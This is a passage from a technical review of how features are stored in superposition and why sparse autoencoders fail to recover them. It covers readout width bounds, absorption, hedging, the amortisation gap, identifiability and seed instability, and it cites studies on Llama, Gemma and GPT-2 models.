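Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout, as the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder does, doesn't avoid the near-quadratic requirement. Neither operation can reverse the order of two readings, so if no threshold separates the inputs with a feature from those without it beforehand, none will afterwards. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU improved R² by shrinking the errors, but a threshold on h could already detect f₁ whenever f₂ was off.

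### Reading most inputs

A network may never encounter the combinations that cause the worst interference. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, therefore fixes a set of k active features and asks how likely a linear readout is to succeed on it if the directions are random. Without noise, all d readings are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

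m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For a fixed tolerance and failure probability, this width grows as k log d. The interference on one feature has a variance of at most k/m, and the chance that it exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2k). Adding up this chance over all d features gives the formula for the width. With 65,536 features, a tolerance of one half and a failure probability of 1%, the width must be about 131 dimensions per active feature. A width of 4,096 is then enough for 31 active features, and 50 would need about 6,600. The bound is somewhat conservative because each step leaves some margin.

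Vompa checked the scaling on synthetic codes with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. The theorem assumes that the directions are independent and uniformly random, and that the choice of active features doesn't depend on them. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

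The results of Vompa and of Garg and colleagues are compatible because they count failures differently. There are about 10¹⁷⁶ ways to choose 50 active features out of 65,536, and Vompa's guarantee allows a small share of them to fail. In the random code of width 4,096, an adversary could pick the 50 features that overlap most with one readout. Their combined interference would be about 2.7, compared with 0.11 for a typical choice. A linear map that has to read every input must handle this case. Compressed sensing also covers every input, but its decoder adapts to each one.

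| Result | Decoder | Inputs covered | Code | Width grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | optimisation for each input | all with at most k active features | suitable, for example random | k log(d/k) |
| Garg and colleagues | one linear map | all with at most k active features | best possible | about k² log d |
| Vompa | one linear map | a given active set, with high probability | random | k log d |

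### Computing takes more width than storing

A layer that can store a set of features may still be too narrow to compute them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that take binary features in superposition and output the logical ANDs of chosen pairs, also in superposition. Storing d′ output features can take as few as about log d′ dimensions if few are active at once, but computing them takes at least on the order of √(d′ log d′) neurons.

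The weights must specify which output goes where. There are 65,536! ways to order 65,536 outputs, so identifying one ordering takes about 954,000 bits. A single square weight matrix with one bit per weight would need a width of at least 977 to hold them. The bound applies to an architecture with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight that can implement every ordering by changing its weights. One particular function may need less. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound.

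Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide a random code must be for simple threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features from it. The width depends on whether the units use the best threshold or one halfway between the two answers, and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or only the probability of making any error. These two error criteria differ because one unlucky input can cause many errors at once. For 65,536 features with 50 active, their formulas give widths between about 8,600 and 12,000. The same approach gives about 2,800 for reading the individual features with the best threshold. A width of 4,096 would therefore be enough to read the individual features, but not to read all their pairwise ANDs this way.

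### Applying the calculation to a real failure

The methods that Huang and colleagues tested on Llama2-7B had trouble separating a city's country from its language. The model's limited width alone doesn't make this unavoidable. Two features need only two dimensions, and a linear readout can cancel the overlap between them unless their directions are parallel. Other active features add interference to both readouts, but that interference doesn't link country to language in particular.

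An investigator can also work backwards from a probe's error rate to the number of active features needed to cause it. Suppose a linear probe in a layer of width 4,096 misclassifies a binary feature on 20% of a balanced test set. In a random code with a threshold halfway between on and off, the typical interference would have to be 0.59, which would take about 1,450 other active features of equal strength. If only a few dozen features are plausibly active, the investigator should look for another cause, such as a badly chosen label, too little training data or a feature direction that is unusually close to others. But the conclusion depends on the feature's strength. If the feature is one-fifth as strong as the others, 58 other active features would produce the same error rate.

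The random code also only approximates the code a real network uses. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a language model's own layers. Even with the best linear readout, their mean squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, while random codes of the same shapes were within 0.05% of it. All 40 also reached a guaranteed worst-case failure with fewer active features than random codes did. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of the same model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the excess seems to come from what the trained model learned. However, the feature directions in a sparse autoencoder are estimates, so these measurements may not describe the network's actual code. Real inputs are not random either, since related features tend to occur together.

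The largest uncertainty is in d, the number of features, and k, the number active at once, which nobody has measured directly in a language model. Adler and Shavit cite a study that extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which its researchers thought was probably orders of magnitude too few. An error in d matters relatively little because the bounds depend on its logarithm. A thousand times more features would raise the width in Vompa's example by only 42%. An error in k matters much more, since the required width grows in proportion to k or nearly to its square. Counting the active entries of a sparse autoencoder doesn't establish k, because the training settings strongly influence the count. The sparse autoencoders Vompa trained on Qwen3-4B used at most 32 active entries per input because Vompa had set that limit.

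## Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

A probe can only look for a feature that the investigator has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is given only activation vectors, so it has to find the feature directions and estimate the feature values at the same time. If it fails to separate two features, the encoder may be inferring the wrong values from a correct dictionary, or the dictionary may contain the wrong directions. Both are limits of the method. The failure would reflect a property of the network only if the network doesn't use the format the SAE assumes, a sparse sum of one-dimensional features.

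### Training a sparse autoencoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, which they applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder has a vector eᵢ and a bias bᵢ for each dictionary entry, and computes how active the entry is on an activation vector h:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder adds up the entries' directions uᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, and a constant vector c:

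ĥ = c + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁‖u₁‖ + a₂‖u₂‖ + … + aₙ‖uₙ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight is λ. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. One common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and needs no penalty. Another, the JumpReLU SAE, sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty counts the active entries.

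Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Dead entries, which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest.

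The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little activity. It doesn't measure whether the dictionary matches the network's true features, so a wrong dictionary can sometimes have a lower loss than the correct one.

### Familiar and new combinations

An encoder can fail even if the dictionary is correct. In the earlier example, three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If the training data contain f₁ together with f₂, and f₂ together with f₃, but never f₁ together with f₃, the encoder can compute f₁ exactly on these data. It takes the dot product of h with a vector whose dot product is 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂. The vector's dot product with w₃ is then −1, so the ReLU returns zero whenever f₁ is off.

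When f₁ and f₃ are both 1, their contributions to the reading cancel, and the encoder outputs 0 for f₁. The search-based decoder from that example still finds the right answer, because its search doesn't depend on which combinations were in the training data. A linear probe has the same weakness as the encoder. A probe trained on the familiar pairs to detect f₁ > 0.5 can be perfect on them, but its accuracy on the new pair is only 62.5% when the values are uniform between 0 and 1.

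In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale. They call the difference between a fixed encoder and a separate optimisation for each input the amortisation gap, because a fixed encoder learns to do inference once, during training, and then reuses what it learned. Each example in their synthetic data had k of d features active, with values between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

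Their per-input method was an algorithm called FISTA. Given a dictionary, it looks for the feature values zᵢ that minimise

½‖h − (z₁u₁ + … + zₙuₙ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

FISTA starts with all values at zero. At each step it adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all by a fixed amount, which sets the small ones to exactly zero. The researchers ran it with the true dictionary and also tested a version that learns the dictionary, DL-FISTA, which alternates between estimating the values and improving the directions. They scored each method by matching its entries to the true features and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

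FISTA, given the true dictionary, scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for every size from 50 to 10,000 features. On new combinations it scored at least 0.83, and a classifier trained on its output detected f₁ > 0.5 with about 97% accuracy. The activations therefore contained the information, and sparse decoding could recover it.

The SAEs did much worse than DL-FISTA, and more data didn't help them. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On the new combinations, classifiers trained on SAE outputs were less accurate than a linear probe on the raw activations.

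### Encoder or dictionary?

DL-FISTA differs from an SAE in both its inference and its dictionary, so this comparison can't show which of the two is at fault in the SAE. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced only the encoder with FISTA. The scores stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary scored about 0.75 to 0.95.

The reported amortisation gap is compatible with the claim that dictionary learning is the main obstacle, because an SAE learns its dictionary together with its encoder. Training that relies on a fixed encoder can produce the wrong directions, which better inference can't repair. Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference either.

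A more powerful encoder didn't fix the problem. In a toy version with three features, an encoder with an added hidden layer of 256 units recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but still mapped every new combination onto a familiar one.

The conclusion needs qualifying for TopK SAEs with 100 features, where most of the fault seems to lie with the encoder. The dictionary was good, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions. FISTA with this dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations, while only about half the entries that the TopK encoder activated were correct. The paper is also inconsistent about whether TopK keeps its advantage at larger sizes. Its text says the advantage disappears, but a figure caption gives similarities above 0.9 throughout.

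DL-FISTA also fails at scale. With 5,000 features, neither it nor the SAEs found the right directions. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 entries on each input, but only about one of them matched any of the ten active features. With 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's score was about 0.3. So the experiments show that the SAE's failure is avoidable when the dictionary is small or already known, but they don't provide a way to avoid it in a large network.

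The true features of real language models are unknown, so the researchers could only compare classifiers trained on each method's output, using eight text-classification data sets from *SAEBench*. On Pythia-70M, a small model, the average accuracy was 92.38% for DL-FISTA and 92.21% for both the SAE and a probe on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 dictionary entries, DL-FISTA scored 95.79%, the raw probe 95.62% and the TopK SAE 94.63%. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight data sets and the raw probe on six.

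These margins are small, and a more accurate classifier doesn't imply a more correct dictionary. The test also doesn't cover the failure studied in the synthetic experiments, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. The test mainly shows that per-input inference is practical with a dictionary of this size.

### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can favour a wrong dictionary even if training works perfectly. Suppose the network has a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, "is the word *short*", with perpendicular directions of length 1. The general feature is on for 25% of inputs, and the specific one is on for 5%, always together with the general one.

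A correct dictionary has one entry for each feature, and both entries are active on "short". The average penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the second entry instead points along the sum of the two features' directions, which has length 1.41, and the first entry is off whenever the word is "short", the reconstruction is still exact but the average penalty falls to 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27. Training therefore favors this solution, although its "starts with S" entry misses a fifth of the words that start with S.

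Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and produced it in a toy model of four features, keeping the firing rates the same. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the entry for the more specific feature absorbed the direction of the more general one, and the other two features were unaffected.

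The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", where a separate entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", but the entry was active strongly enough to contribute about as much of the probe's direction as the main entry usually did.

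Two interventions showed that the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" entry to zero changed the model's preference for S as the first letter much more than removing any other entry did. Once the probe's direction was removed from the "short" entry, setting that entry to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had the general feature available on "short", where a linear probe could read it, but the SAE had assigned it to another entry, which is a limit of the method rather than entanglement in the network.

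Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds trained by other researchers, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. The measure used in these tests probably missed some cases. *SAEBench* found absorption that the measure had overlooked when SAEs were inspected by hand, and extended it to cover entries that lose only part of a feature and features that several entries absorb together.

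Better inference alone wouldn't solve the problem, because DL-FISTA also penalises total activity, and in the "short" example that penalty favours the wrong dictionary. The synthetic data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues had no such hierarchies, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

### Hedging and the wrong level of sparsity

The reconstruction term can also produce wrong directions if the SAE has too few entries. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is on for 20% of inputs. B is on for 60% of the inputs where A is on and 10% of the others. The SAE has only one entry, which is active at value 1 whenever A is on.

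If the entry's direction is exactly that of A, the constant vector can at best supply B's average, and the mean squared error is 0.16. If the direction is A plus half of B, the error falls to 0.12. The best share of B is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This share would be zero if A and B were independent, and negative if they tended to exclude each other.

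Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. It happens only when the SAE has fewer entries than the network has features and those features are correlated. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold for language models, and they find that the effect worsens as the SAE gets narrower. They also suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than supervised methods.

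Absorption and hedging have different causes, so they need different remedies. Removing the sparsity penalty would not stop hedging, because the merger reduces the reconstruction error. In the example, the penalty slightly discourages the merger because the merged direction is longer. Adding a second entry would eliminate hedging there, but nobody knows how many entries a real network would need.

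The number of entries that may be active at once also matters, because an entry that has to stay inactive can't represent its feature on that input. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features. SAEs that also averaged 11 active entries learned the true features exactly. With only 5, every entry mixed in parts of correlated features. With 18, some entries were mixtures, but many were still correct. In a smaller example with 2 active features, an average of 1.8 active entries was low enough to cause mixing. Features that tended to exclude each other entered the mixtures with negative signs, as the hedging calculation would predict.

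An investigator who doesn't know the true number should therefore worry more about setting it too low than too high. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with few active entries tended to have precise entries that missed many cases, and SAEs with many active entries had the opposite problem. The cleanest first-letter entries came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active entries in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best values differed between letters, so they don't give an estimate of how many features the model uses.

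### The error that remains

Even large SAEs leave part of each activation vector unexplained. In 2024, researchers did not know whether this remainder consisted of features that a larger dictionary would eventually learn or of something that no SAE could represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out by dividing the error h − ĥ into parts.

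One study fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the activation vector. If an SAE lacks an entry for some feature, its error contains that feature's direction, and a linear map can often detect the feature in the activations and predict the error. The predictable part is called linear error, and the rest is called nonlinear error. In SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

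Then they compared SAEs of different widths with about the same number of active entries. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the SAEs became wider, but the nonlinear error stayed nearly constant. They concluded that the features still missing from the dictionary must be in the linear part. By extending the trend to even larger SAEs, they divided the error into three parts: missing features that a larger dictionary would capture, linear error that would remain at any width, and nonlinear error. This division depends on the trends continuing beyond the sizes they measured.

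Further tests supported the distinction between linear and nonlinear error. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear error, and their entries were less interpretable. Inserting either kind of error into the network worsened next-word prediction in proportion to the error's size.

However, a sparse autoencoder's error can be nonlinear even when all the network's features are linear. With the three directions at 120 degrees, the simple ReLU readout is exact for single features, but when f₁ and f₂ are both 1, it makes an error of half of w₁ + w₂. A linear map that is zero on w₁ and w₂ must also be zero on their sum, so no linear map can predict the error in every case. Every feature in this example has a single direction, and the error comes entirely from the encoder.

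Engels and colleagues tested for such encoder errors with gradient pursuit, which recalculates the activities for each input while keeping the dictionary fixed. Gradient pursuit increased the variance explained but reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced the nonlinear error more.

This makes the encoder an unlikely source of most of the nonlinear error, but the dictionary may still be a source. Experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues later showed that better inference also helps little when the dictionary's directions are wrong. The remaining error could therefore come from a poor dictionary or from the network storing some information in another format.

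In a more recent study, the part of the error that could be explained seemed to come mostly from the dictionary. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, predicted the error of a 50,000-entry SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B from the activities of its own entries, using a linear term and a term for products of pairs. Together they removed 23.4% of the error. The linear term made up 95.5% of the correction, and adding a linear function of the activities is equivalent to changing the decoder's directions. Only the remaining 4.5% of the correction could reflect combinations that a sum of separate features can't express. The comparison limited the SAE to its 250 most active entries, which may have caused some of the error.

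### Circles

In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, every feature a network uses has its own direction, so a single exception refutes it. The weak version requires this of only some features. The best-known possible exception is the day of the week. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activation vectors for the seven days lie roughly on a circle in calendar order.

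If a model represents the day of the week as a single two-dimensional feature, an SAE can't represent it with one dictionary entry. It can still reconstruct each day exactly by using seven entries, one active per day, with neighboring directions about 51 degrees apart. A point halfway between two neighboring days would need two entries, each with an activity of 0.55. The loss is low, but the investigator can't tell from the dictionary that the seven entries belong together.

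A circle can also arise from separate one-dimensional features that are correlated. Suppose each day of the week is its own feature with a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and 0.1 between all other pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component weights all days equally and has a variance of 2.4. The next two each have a variance of 1.4, and their weights for day j are cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7), which are the coordinates of seven points on a circle. The other four components have variances of 0.72 or 0.18. A linear layer that can keep only three components will therefore keep the circle.

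Prieto and colleagues built small word networks in which every word was a separate feature, but the months still formed a circle. They repeated the experiment on a second collection of web text and found an ordered circle for the days of the week. The circles were already visible in the word data before training. A circular plot alone therefore does not show that a network has a two-dimensional feature.

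A better test is whether the network uses the positions between the days. Engels and others had earlier found that adding a time of day shifts the representation of a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle were a continuous clock. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers moved the activation vector around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured how the later layers and the output changed. The steps had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. The low-sensitivity regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like seven spokes. Part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those words. Moving around the circle at a late layer had a smoother effect, which they attribute to late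 layers representing the predicted output rather than the day itself.

Researchers also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Prompts with clock times shifted the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees within the plane of the circle, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the vector along the circle towards the next day had almost no effect, but moving it in a direction outside the plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from natural text also formed seven clusters.

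For the days of the week, the evidence now favours seven separate states over a continuous two-dimensional feature. An SAE with one entry per day may therefore describe this part of the model reasonably well, though it would still hide the calendar order. This result doesn't necessarily extend to other curved representations, such as the number spirals that Lee and colleagues list for several language models. Each would need its own test of the positions between points.

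### Onion codes

Onion codes are a clearer mismatch with the format of an SAE. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2024 study by Csordás and others found that gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time, use concentric layers to represent a token's position, distinguishing positions by the size of a vector more than by its direction.

A one-dimensional example shows why this is a problem. Let s₁ and s₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and store them as

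h = s₁ + 0.1s₂

The four possible values of h are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. A decoder can take the sign of h to get s₁, subtract s₁ from h, and take the sign of the remainder to get s₂. But the best linear decoder for s₂ has an R² of only 0.01. An SAE entry doesn't help either, because its direction identifies the feature and the size of its activation represents the feature's strength, so 1.1 and 0.9 would appear as a stronger and a weaker instance of the same feature.

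This kind of failure is a property of the network, because the network stores the information in a form that a sparse dictionary of directions doesn't separate. Onion codes refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but the survey lists them only for GRUs, which doesn't show that they are common in language models.

### Attributing a failure

An investigator whose SAE fails to separate two features can check for most of these faults directly:

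| Fault | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature values | fixed encoder | keep the dictionary and optimise the values for each input |
| Absorption | sparsity penalty | probe for the general feature on inputs where its entry is inactive |
| Hedging | too few entries | train a wider SAE |
| Mixed directions | too few active entries | retrain with more active entries |
| Nonlinear error | undetermined | improve both the dictionary and the inference, and see what remains |
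| Curved or onion code | network | test whether intermediate positions or sizes change behaviour |

These checks can show that a failure came from the method, but not that it came from the model. If a wider SAE separates the features, the earlier failure was a limit of the method. If it doesn't, the wider SAE may have a different fault. For example, a wide SAE can avoid hedging but still show absorption.

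Absorption is a particular risk for the country and language of a city. Every mention of Paris is also a mention of a place in France where people speak French, so an entry for "Paris" can absorb both attributes. Replacing that entry would then change country and language together, even if the network stored them along separate directions. An SAE's failure to separate the two is therefore weak evidence that Llama2-7B entangles them. Absorption does not explain why the five supervised methods failed, because they learned from labelled attributes rather than a sparsity penalty.

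## Whether there is one correct set of features

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation vector exactly, with the right size and the right sparsity, and still contain the wrong feature directions. Suppose the true features are the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Exactly two are active on every input, each pair equally often, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because the three directions sum to zero, a dictionary of the reversed directions, −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃, also reconstructs every vector exactly. For example, if f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, the activation vector is w₁ + 0.5w₂, which equals 0.5(−w₂) + 1(−w₃). The reversed dictionary never uses more than two entries per input, and its average total activity is 1, the same as for the original.

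The two dictionaries disagree about which features are active. Under either one, the activations fill the same regular hexagon evenly, so networks built from the two sets of features would produce identical data. The features are therefore non-identifiable, meaning that more data wouldn't show which set is correct. If only one feature were active at a time, the points would lie on three rays, and the reversed dictionary would need two entries for each point. An investigator who assumed one active feature per input could then rule out the reversed dictionary.

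### Independent factors

Early work on disentangled representations mostly relied on a different assumption, that the underlying factors of the data are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough to identify the factors. For any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions turn them into new factors with exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones almost everywhere.

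Every case can be reduced to the round cloud by rescaling each factor nonlinearly so that it follows a bell curve. The rescaled factors form a round cloud, so a rotation mixes them without changing their distribution. Undoing the rescaling then restores the original distribution. For example, two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.5 and 0.9. On the bell curve these become 0 and 1.28. A rotation by 45 degrees gives −0.91 and 0.91, and undoing the rescaling gives 0.18 and 0.82. If the second original factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, both new factors become 0.5, so changing one original factor changes both new ones.

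Any function that generates images from the original factors can be adapted to generate the same images from the new ones by first converting the new factors back to the originals. A method that uses only the images therefore can't identify which factors are the real ones. If its output is disentangled with respect to one set, it is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem allows any function from factors to data, so it doesn't rule out recovering the factors under stronger assumptions, such as linearity. A classical result on independent component analysis is that independent factors can be recovered from linear mixtures, up to order and scale, if the factors don't follow bell curves. For example, the values of two independent, uniformly distributed factors fill a square, which a linear map turns into a parallelogram whose edges show the two factors' directions. Assuming the linear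 representation hypothesis can therefore make features identifiable. However, the classical result requires at least as many measurements as factors, so it doesn't cover superposition.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. A setting chosen by its score on one data set did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same data set with the same score, but only 59.3% of the time on another data set. These were small image models, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but the theorem still holds.

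If the factors are correlated, a method that assumes they are independent can return the wrong features. Suppose two factors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a method that requires uncorrelated outputs cannot return the true factors and may return the sum and difference instead. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

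Weak supervision can help even when it doesn't label any factor. Suppose an investigator knows that two images differ in exactly one factor, but not which one. In the example above, one such pair has the values (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) in the original factors, and (0.18, 0.82) and (0.5, 0.5) in the mixed factors. Both mixed factors change, so the investigator can reject them. Locatello and colleagues recommended research on this kind of grouping information, on data with a time order, and on data that a learner can interact with.

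### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can make the features identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions. Suppose at most two features are active on any input. Each pair of features spans a plane, so the activations lie on a collection of planes. Two planes that share a feature meet in a line along that feature's direction. An investigator who can find the planes can therefore recover the directions from their intersections.

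This argument requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent if k features can be active at once. Otherwise, planes without a common feature might also meet in a line, which would look like a feature. In three dimensions, for instance, any two planes through the origin share a line. The hexagon example fails the condition because three directions in a plane can't be linearly independent.

The other condition is that the feature values vary enough. If two features always have equal values when they are active together, the points lie on a single line and don't determine the plane. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier theorems that prove uniqueness under such conditions, but only among dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

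A unique correct set of features is useful only if training finds it. Shi and colleagues describe one analysis in which even the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. They also describe a variant of the SAE that is guaranteed to recover the features if the activations follow a stated statistical model.

### Features that always occur together

If f₂ is always half of f₁, the activations contain only the combined direction w₁ + 0.5w₂. Any other pair of directions with the same combination would give the same data, so no analysis of these data can separate the two features. If the features are active on the same inputs but their values vary independently, the data determine the plane that contains both directions. Assuming sparsity still doesn't locate the directions within that plane, because both features are always active together. Locating them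 would take another assumption, such as independence.

Peng and colleagues therefore require that, for every pair of features, each is absent on some share of the inputs where the other is present. Whether this holds depends on the data set, so a test of country and language needs cities such as Montreal.

Sometimes one feature implies another but not the reverse, as "is the word *short*" implies "starts with S". Call the general feature f₁ and the specific one f₂. For any number λ,

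f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

The right-hand side is another valid dictionary, so the direction of the specific feature is undetermined. If λ is positive, each entry stays active on exactly the same inputs. If λ is −1 and both features have the value 1 on "short", the general entry is off for that word, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. On those inputs, the general entry would have to be negative, which their theory doesn't allow.

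### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different dictionaries. This implies that the features are not identifiable, that training does not always find them, or both. SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on one of the feedforward networks inside Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across different starting weights. The researchers saw similar disagreement at several layers of three language models. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

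Low overlap doesn't by itself show that the features are non-identifiable. One of the SAEs might have trained badly, in which case its loss should be higher. The dictionaries could also be too small to hold all the features, so that each contains a different selection of correct ones. For example, if each dictionary were a random selection of 131,000 from 437,000 equally useful features, two of them would share about 30% of their entries even though every entry was correct.

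In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each SAE feature the probability that an independently trained SAE contains a similar one. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

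Although the unstable features did not reappear individually, together they occupied low-dimensional subspaces that did, so they were not just noise. A small example shows how this can happen. In three dimensions, the directions (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3 are perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the three axes, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. An investigator who requires at least 0.7 for a match would conclude that the two sets have nothing in common.

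Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that features often depend on the seed because SAEs can divide the same subspace along different axes. If so, the subspace is a more reliable finding than the features inside it. They also pooled the distinct features from several seeds to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much variance.

### Feature splitting and canonical units

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. A larger SAE trained on the same activations often learns several narrower features in place of one broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. In an early example from Anthropic, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

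In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger dictionaries approach a final list of features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its members can be broken down further. Their main experiments used eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

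To test completeness, they inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there. Entries whose cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 entries had 657 without a close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

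Larger SAEs also learn combinations of simpler features. This is a more serious problem for the idea of a canonical set than the incompleteness of small dictionaries, which larger ones could eventually fix. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries needs two active entries to represent a blue square, while one with nine entries can have a single entry for each combination. As in absorption, the combined entry lowers the sparsity penalty, so training pushes the larger SAE to replace the simpler features with combinations.

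To look for such combinations, they trained one SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

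The meta-SAE result is good evidence that many directions share interpretable parts. It is weaker evidence that the original entries are only combinations of such parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. Separate features can also have overlapping directions because they occur together, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list, and they advise investigators to choose the size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

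### The atomic theory

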